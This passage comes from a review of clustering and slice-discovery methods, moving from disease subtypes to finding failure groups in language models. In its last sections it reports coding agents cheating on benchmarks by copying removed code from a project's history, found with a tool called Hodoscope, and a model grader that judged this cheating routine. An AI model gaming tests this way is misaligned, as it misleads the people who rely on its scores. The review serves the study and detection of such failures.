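| Severe insulin-deficient | 17.5% | Low insulin production without antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15.3% | High insulin resistance and body mass index |
| Mild obesity-related | 21.6% | High body mass index without high insulin resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39.1% | Older at diagnosis |

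The clusters reappeared in three more cohorts from Sweden and Finland, with 1,466, 844 and 3,485 patients. They also differed in outcomes the algorithm hadn't used. Kidney disease was most common in the insulin-resistant cluster, and eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient one. These clusters therefore have much better support than the three subgroups from New York, partly because other researchers needed only six measurements to test them.

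But the subtypes can reappear in new cohorts without being separate diseases, because k-means can make similar cuts in every cohort even if the data have no gaps, as with the evenly filled line. The evidence is stronger for the autoimmune group, which is defined by antibodies that point to a distinct cause.

In *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes compared with models based on simple clinical features*, Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019) used data from two clinical trials, each with more than 4,000 patients, to test whether the clusters were useful even without gaps between them. They again found the four clusters of patients without antibodies. These clusters differed in how quickly blood sugar control worsened, how often kidney disease developed and how well drugs worked.

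The study then compared the clusters with models that used ordinary measurements on a continuous scale. Age at diagnosis alone explained about as much of the difference in blood sugar control as the clusters did. Kidney function at the start of the trial predicted kidney disease better than the clusters did, and simple clinical features were better for choosing a drug for each patient. The kidney comparison was slightly unfair to the clusters, because kidney function wasn't one of the measurements that defined them. The age comparison doesn't have this problem, because age was one of those measurements.

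Clusters lose information because they treat everyone in a group alike. Suppose a risk rises in a straight line with one measurement, and patients are spread evenly across its range. If an analyst divides them into k equal groups, the group averages explain

1 − 1/k²

of the variation that the measurement itself explains. Two groups keep 75% and four keep about 94%, so grouping by a single measurement costs little. The loss is greater when a few clusters have to summarise several measurements. If the risk depends equally on four unrelated measurements, four clusters could divide two of them in half and ignore the rest. They would then keep only 37.5% of the explained variation.

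Groups can be better than a simple continuous score when the risk jumps at a boundary, or when the score leaves out an important combination of features. They are also easier to remember and discuss, which may be enough reason for doctors to use them. But Dennis and colleagues' results suggest that the measurements are better for predicting what will happen to an individual patient.

### Depression subtypes and a null model

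Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2017) claimed to have found four biological subtypes of depression in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*. They used brain scans to measure how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while people rested. Their full dataset included 1,188 people, but they derived the subtypes from 220 patients.

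They first selected brain connections that were correlated with the patients' symptoms. Next, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds one weighted sum of connections and one of symptoms that are as strongly correlated as possible:

maximise corr(Σ aᵢxᵢ, Σ bⱼyⱼ)

Here the x values are connections, the y values are symptoms, and a and b are the weights. They calculated two such pairs of sums and clustered the patients by the two sums of connections.

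This method can find strong correlations in noise. If there are as many connections as patients, some weighted sum of the connections will usually match the symptoms exactly, even if the connections and symptoms are all random numbers. Selecting connections beforehand because they correlate with symptoms makes the problem worse, and is a form of double dipping.

Drysdale and colleagues tested their results on people outside the original sample. Their classifiers distinguished patients of each subtype from healthy people with a sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%. But this doesn't show that patients fall into four groups, since a classifier could learn to separate healthy people from any four sections of a continuous range of patients. The subtypes also responded differently to magnetic stimulation of the brain, with about four in five patients improving in one subtype and about a quarter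 in another. This evidence is more relevant because treatment response wasn't used to form the groups.

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression, anxiety or both. Like Drysdale and colleagues, they found very high correlations between brain connections and symptoms, but the best number of clusters was three instead of four. They also ran two tests that the original study had not.

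To test the correlations, they shuffled the symptoms among the patients and repeated the whole analysis, including the selection of connections. The shuffled data gave similarly high correlations, so the real ones weren't significant. To test the clusters, they generated artificial patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with the same overall spread as the real data and clustered them the same way. The real clusters weren't significantly more distinct than the artificial ones.

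These tests show that the procedure can produce convincing correlations and clusters from data that contain neither, but they don't prove that the four subtypes are false. Dinga and colleagues had fewer patients and a broader mix of diagnoses, so they could have missed a real effect. They also had no data on brain stimulation, so they couldn't test the treatment result. Members of the original team later recommended a version of canonical correlation that penalises large weights, to reduce the risk of fitting noise.

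### Which tests made the difference?

Ahlqvist and colleagues found similar diabetes clusters again in new patients. For the depression subtypes, Drysdale and colleagues showed only that they could distinguish new patients from healthy people, which is weaker support. Loughrey and colleagues' second cohort gave still weaker support, because they chose the group in it partly by its outcome. The check with two marker genes avoided that problem.

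Comparing the subtypes with a null model tests whether there are separate groups at all, which checking them in new patients can't do. The depression subtypes did badly on this test. The diabetes clusters might also do badly and still be useful, because their practical value depends on how well they predict complications.

Comparing groups on an outcome that wasn't used to form them guards against double dipping, since patients grouped by HER2 will differ in HER2 but need not differ in survival. A difference in that outcome still doesn't show that the groups are the best summary of the patients. The hardest test for the diabetes clusters was a comparison with continuous measurements, and none of the breast cancer studies described here reports an equivalent comparison.

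Researchers should also check whether a patient stays in the same group when measured again. *Cancer Genomics* gives the example of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour with four proposed subtypes based on gene activity. Samples from different parts of one tumour can have different profiles, and the profile can change after treatment, so a subtype may describe the sample more than the patient.

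### Testing a model instead of a patient

Engineers can apply the same tests to an error slice, usually much faster. Loughrey and colleagues needed ten years of follow-up to compare relapse rates, whereas a developer can run a model on 1,000 new X-rays in minutes. Someone still has to label those X-rays correctly. They must be new because a fixed classifier gives the same predictions when it is run again on the same images.

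Developers can also change one feature of an input and run the model again, whereas doctors can't change one gene's activity in a patient's tumour and watch the disease run its course a second time. For example, developers can digitally remove only the chest drain from an X-ray and see whether the model still detects the collapsed lung. A different answer would be direct evidence that the drain matters, provided the editing left no traces that affected the model.

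The comparison with continuous scores also applies to models. If an image classifier fails more often as pictures get darker, any cutoff for "dark photographs" is arbitrary, and an engineer would learn more from a curve of error rate against brightness. A slice is a natural way to describe a failure that depends on a chest drain, because the drain is either present or absent.

However, results about a model can go out of date sooner than results about a disease. Retraining may remove an error slice or create another, and a new hospital scanner changes the inputs even if the model stays the same. Developers therefore need to repeat the test after such changes, which is easier if they have defined the slice by a description. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" still selects the same X-rays after retraining, but a cluster in the model's own features may not, because retraining changes those features.

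## Do these methods work on language models and unsafe behaviour?

Several methods can find groups of errors in language models when each question has a checkable answer. There is much less evidence on whether they work for unsafe behaviour, and the best of it concerns AI agents that cheat on coding tests.

The DEIM benchmark tested language models only as classifiers, with one right label per text. A chatbot's answers are open-ended, so a developer can't check them against a label. A second model often grades them instead, and it makes mistakes. The chatbot can also fail on a prompt in one attempt and succeed in the next.

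### A prompt has a failure probability

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model is meant to pick the most likely word every time. Because of this randomness, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each attempt at a prompt as the toss of a biased coin and estimates the prompt's failure probability as the fraction of attempts that fail.

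In the first experiment, Gemma 3N, a small open model, answered each safety prompt 100 times at each temperature. It failed on about 5.5% of attempts at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. The failures included giving harmful answers and answering requests it should have refused.

An average failure rate of 5.5% across 200 prompts could mean that 11 prompts fail every time, or that all 200 fail about once in 18 attempts. The 11 prompts could be an error slice, but there is no slice to find if all 200 are equally risky. Trying each prompt once gives about 11 failures in either case.

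Broadwater's second experiment suggests that some prompts fail consistently and others only occasionally. Four models answered about 225 prompts three times each at temperature 0. They failed on 14.4% of attempts, but 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, and several prompts failed all three times. Over 20 to 100 attempts, some prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and some models sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. The estimated failure rates for most prompts settled after about 20 to 50 attempts.

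Three attempts can't show that a prompt is safe. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ:

| True failure probability | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% | 82% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 36% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 1% | under 0.01% |

Broadwater concludes that tests with few attempts underestimate risk. More attempts do find more prompts that fail at least once, but the expected average failure rate is the same with one attempt per prompt as with 100. The rise in the average that Broadwater reports therefore needs another explanation.

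Trying each prompt only once makes the errors used for slice discovery noisy. If two prompts each fail 30% of the time, there is a 42% chance that one will fail and the other succeed when each is tried once. Mapper with an error filter would then place them at opposite ends of the graph. Using each prompt's failure rate over 20 attempts as the filter would mostly prevent this.

Repeating prompts is less useful for measuring the failure rate of a whole slice. With n prompts and m attempts at each, the variance of the estimate is

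(B + W/m) / n

where B is the variance of the failure probability between prompts and W is the average of p(1 − p). If the total number of attempts is fixed, the variance is smallest at m = 1, so a developer should try as many different prompts as possible.

### Mining a fixed set of questions

Ordinary errors fall into groups. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) cites a study that sorted the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories. A few categories accounted for most of the failures. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple text filters matched 51.7% of one small model's errors in a specialised programming language. A single filter, which looked for three operators that don't exist in the language, matched 35% of the errors.

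Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, look for such groups in an existing benchmark:

1. A language model describes the skill that each question tests, without mentioning the question's content.
2. K-means divides the questions by the embeddings of these descriptions, then divides each group again, until every question is on its own.
3. A language model names each group by summarising the names of its subgroups.
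4. The program reports a group if the tested model's accuracy on it is significantly below a chosen threshold and the same is true of its larger subgroups.

GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 75.1% of the questions about counting combinations and arrangements in a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. These figures are easier to interpret than the error rate of a Domino slice, because EvalTree groups questions without using the model's errors, so its groups include questions the model got right.

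The program tests many groups without correcting for the number of tests, and Zeng and colleagues leave it to the user to compensate with a stricter threshold. They checked the weak groups on new questions, which they assigned to groups by skill description. Accuracy generally stayed below the threshold, even when the new questions came from a different mathematics dataset. This check resembles the confirmation procedure described earlier and is good evidence that most of the weak groups are real.

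The EvalTree paper compares its method with two others on simulated results with ten planted weaknesses. The groups EvalTree found usually matched the planted weaknesses best. When each method had to list 20 weaknesses, the other two cost about 8 and 20 times as much to run as EvalTree.

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions mainly by which models fail them and gives only a small weight to what the questions are about. From 1,253 questions that at least one leading model had failed, the method formed 25 clusters, most containing questions from several benchmarks.

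The silhouette coefficient was only about 0.12, so Saban shuffled each model's results among the questions 1,000 times for comparison. No shuffled dataset scored as high as the real one. But Saban kept the cluster labels from the real data instead of reclustering each shuffled dataset. Those labels would fit shuffled results badly even if the real data had no separate groups, so the test is much too easy to pass.

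A better test left out one model at a time and predicted which clusters that model would do badly on. Predictions based on the most similar other model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. Some of the pattern therefore carries over to new models, although much of it is due to some questions being hard for every model.

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the failures that those questions cause. It can also make a narrow failure look general, as with the TruthfulQA groups that turned out to follow a few templates.

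### Asking a person which errors belong together

An engineer who has seen one strange error may want to find others like it. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give two wrong answers from GPT-5 as an example: that Montreal is further north than London, and that a traveller from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Perhaps the model made both errors because it associates cold places with the north.

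The method trains a small classifier to recognise members of a slice. In each round, the method selects an example, often the one with the least certain classification, and a person judges whether it belongs to the slice. That judgement becomes training data for the next round.

The team tested this on a public dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal features of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used the dataset's existing slice labels in place of the person's answers. With 250 of the 12,504 available labels, the best classifier was 85.8% accurate at predicting whether a comment belonged to the "disagree" slice, which was defined by readers' reactions.

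That figure is the highest test accuracy among the settings the team tried, so it is probably a little too high. It is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the slice. If 80% of comments were outside the slice, a classifier that always predicted "not in the slice" would be right 80% of the time.

Slices about identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in them share obvious words. The "disagree" and "sad" slices hardly improved when a simpler classifier had fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that make readers sad may have few words in common.

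People had defined all these slices in advance, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can discover an unknown one. It measured how efficiently a classifier can learn to recognise a slice, not whether Llama made more mistakes on it. After a search, the method could still help turn a suspected slice into a rule that an engineer can test on new data.

### Searching for new failures

A developer can avoid the limits of a fixed benchmark by generating questions. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tree search. Each node contains a question, a reference answer and the tested model's answer. A language model writes new questions from old ones, either by changing details to explore a known weakness or by moving to a topic the search hasn't covered. It can search the web and run code to check the reference answers.

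To decide where to search next, the algorithm gives each question v that descends from question u a score:

failure rate of v's variations + β √(ln N(u) / N(v))

N counts how many times the algorithm has generated a variation from a question, and β sets how much it favours questions with few variations. Suppose β is 0.5 and N(u) is 20. A question with 6 failures in 10 variations scores 0.6 + 0.27 = 0.87, while one with 1 failure in 2 variations scores 0.5 + 0.61 = 1.11. The algorithm explores the second question because it has little evidence about that question.

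After the search, the program embeds each failed question together with a description of the mistake and groups the failures with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves outliers ungrouped. A language model then describes each group, using typical failures from the middle of the group and failures from the edge paired with similar questions that the tested model got right. These pairs should help keep the descriptions from becoming too broad, much like the counter-examples that Johnson and colleagues proposed for human users.

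Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, with 100 search steps for each of five starting benchmarks. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. For four models, the team also compared the resulting groups with those from the original benchmarks:

| Model | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from search | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30 | 10 | 11 |
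| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60 | 19 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114 | 11 | 14 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25 | 18 | 11 |

The search produced more groups, but not many more grouped failures. Llama had about 240 grouped failures in both cases, in 4 groups without the search and 19 with it. When the team clustered equal numbers of failures from both sources together, few groups contained failures from both, which suggests that the search found new kinds of failure. Some of that separation could come from differences in how the generated questions were written. In a separate comparison covering five of the 12 models, the search left 32% to 51% of the failures ungrouped.

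The number of groups depends partly on the model that writes the questions, so five groups don't necessarily mean five separate weaknesses. In one comparison, GPT-5.2 had five groups and an error rate of 29%. It had ten groups when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, and also ten when Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, with an error rate of 46% in the Llama case.

Some apparent failures are also due to wrong reference answers. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers they checked to be right. If each of the other 6.4% caused a right answer to be recorded as a failure, they would account for more than a fifth of a 29% error rate.

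A search can collect many examples of a weakness that hardly appears in a benchmark. A fixed pool is better for estimating how common the weakness is, provided the pool resembles real use. PROBELLM's error rates can't provide that estimate, because the algorithm is designed to move towards questions the model gets wrong. PROBELLM is also limited to questions with checkable answers, and Huang and colleagues leave open-ended ones for later work.

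Neither approach shows why a model fails. In *TRUE*, Yang (2026) proposes adding a suspected cause to problems the model solved, removing it from problems it failed to solve, and measuring how accuracy changes. This would test a group's description more directly than finding more examples that fit it.

### Current models and easy questions

The strongest models now make few mistakes on simple questions, but they can answer a question correctly once and then fail on a repeat or a close variant. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related prompts. The best five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. The average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family.

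Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time gets all four of four independent attempts right only 88.5% of the time, so the lower figure doesn't by itself show that the failures have anything in common.

The types of question give better evidence of a shared weakness. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less on these tasks than on text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses in a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

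The 73% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it depends on how many of the prompts were visual and how the team chose them. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The result therefore shows a broad weakness on questions already known to be difficult for models, but it doesn't measure how often the models misread ordinary pictures.

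Clustering did help to design this test. The team annotated and clustered 500 pilot prompts to identify 23 narrow skills, then wrote new prompts for each skill. Many of the pilot prompts came from public examples of AI failures, so the clustering organised known failures rather than uncovering hidden ones.

### When the grader is wrong

Checking an answer against a reference is fairly easy for a language model. In Huang and colleagues' human evaluation, the reviewers always agreed with the model grader. It is harder to judge whether an open-ended answer is harmful or whether an agent has really carried out an attack.

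Saban applied FailureScope to 630 records of agents under attack, and the method found a failure in the model grader. For one class of attacks, the attack success rate according to the grader differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the rate found by checking what the agents had executed.

Human graders can mislead a search too. EvalTree analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In one group of prompts, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above the much stronger GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. A developer who trusted the votes would have treated GPT-4's refusals as a weakness and might have trained it to be less safe.

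When unsafe answers are rare, most of a good grader's flags can be false alarms, just as a fairly accurate tagging model can fill a rare slice with the wrong images. For example, if 1% of answers are unsafe, and the grader flags 95% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones, about two thirds of the flagged answers are safe.

The grader's false alarms may well form a coherent group, for instance if it flags any answer that mentions poison. Such a group would pass a test on held-out data, because the grader would make the same mistake there. To rule this out, someone has to check a sample of the group another way, such as by reading the answers or looking at what an agent's commands did.

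### What has been found about unsafe behaviour

The most direct evidence comes from Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, who searched for misbehaviour by AI agents without first specifying what it would look like. Their tool summarises each action an agent takes, embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. It then compares how densely the actions of different groups fill each part of the map:

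Δ(x) = density of one group at x − average density of the other groups at x

The groups can be different models on one benchmark, or one model on different tasks. A high value marks behaviour that is unusually common in one group, and a person reads some of those actions to decide whether anything is wrong. The map may distort distances, as the maps of cells did. But because that person judges the actions themselves, a distortion is more likely to waste time than to create a false finding.

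The tool found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the organisers removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the organisers fixed this, the scores of five models fell by 12 to 31 percentage points. One of them, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

The team also tested the tool on two benchmarks where researchers already knew that agents had cheated. In one of these, 79 of a model's 4,006 actions, or 2.0%, used the project's history. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would read, on average, up to and including the first confirmed case:

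| How the reviewer chose actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| HDBSCAN clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading by a factor of about 6 to 23. Ordinary clustering was much less reliable, and on SWE-bench it was three times slower than reading actions at random. The comparison between groups seems to matter a lot, especially on ImpossibleBench, where removing it raised the average number of actions read from 4 to 62.

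A model grader cannot replace this kind of search. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking through the project's history, Claude called the action routine. It recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. The search can help by identifying behaviour for graders to check. Descriptions of behaviour that Hodoscope had found raised the AUC of some weaker graders by up to 6.5 points.

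The evidence is still narrow. All three tests involve coding agents, and cheating on a benchmark, though unwanted, is much less dangerous than, say, helping with an attack. The method also depends on a difference between groups, so it could miss misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them. The team measured how soon a reviewer finds one case, not the discovery rate.

*Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system for clustering real conversations with its Claude models. An analysis of millions of conversations revealed coordinated attempts at misuse, including automated spam spread across several accounts, and Anthropic has also used the system to improve its other safety tools. Clustering can therefore reveal patterns of misuse that a single conversation might not, although nobody knows how much misuse the clusters missed. This evidence is about what users were trying to do, so it doesn't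 show which prompts make the model behave unsafely.

The other work provides little evidence about finding unsafe behaviour. Broadwater measured unsafe answers but didn't search for hidden groups of them. The toxic-comment experiment concerned slices of human-written text, not toxic answers from Llama. Saban's and Zeng's results on unsafe requests mainly exposed bad grading.

### One prompt in 10,000

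The cheating that Hodoscope found was fairly common, but a dangerous type of prompt might make up only 1 in 10,000 prompts. A random pool of 50,000 prompts would then contain five examples on average. Carlsson and colleagues ignored groups with fewer than 15 members in both of their Mapper experiments, and the chance that the pool contains 15 or more examples is about 1 in 4,400.

A larger pool helps, but the numbers grow quickly:

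| Goal | Random prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 15 examples on average | 150,000 |
| A 95% chance of at least 15 examples | about 219,000 |
| 15 failures on average, if the model fails on 40% of the examples | 375,000 |
| 15 failures on average, if it fails on 5% | 3 million |

These figures assume that each prompt is tried once and that the search puts every example in the same group. If the search also included 0.1% of the other prompts in the pool of 50,000, the group would contain five dangerous prompts and about 50 harmless ones. A developer who set aside half the data to confirm the group would need twice as many prompts.

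Five examples can be enough to confirm a weakness that someone has already described. If a model fails on 1% of prompts overall, the chance of it failing on five particular prompts by luck is 1 in 10 billion. Discovering the weakness is harder, because someone has to notice that those five failures belong together among about 500 others in the pool. Lowering the minimum group size to five would also let through many more groups that formed by chance.

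Repeated attempts are useful here because new examples are so scarce. If each of the five prompts fails 5% of the time, trying each one once will reveal no failures 77% of the time. With 20 attempts at each, that chance falls to 0.6%. But a developer doesn't yet know which five prompts are dangerous, so they would have to run all 50,000 prompts 20 times and grade a million answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how risk grows with use by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce an unwanted answer, then extrapolating from the riskiest prompts. The forecast requires that the test prompts resemble future ones and that the trend among the riskiest prompts continues beyond the range tested. A developer can use it to predict that failures will appear among millions of users, but not to identify the type of prompt that will cause them.

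If a developer suspects that a particular type of prompt causes failures, they can make up for a shortage of examples by generating more. They can write 200 prompts of that type, measure the failure rate, and multiply it by how common the type is in real use. For example, if 5% of these prompts fail and the type makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts, a service that receives 10 million prompts a day would have about 1,000 prompts of this type and 50 failures every day. If nobody suspects the type, a search like PROBELLM's will find it only if the model writing the questions happens to produce prompts of that type and the grader labels the answer unsafe.
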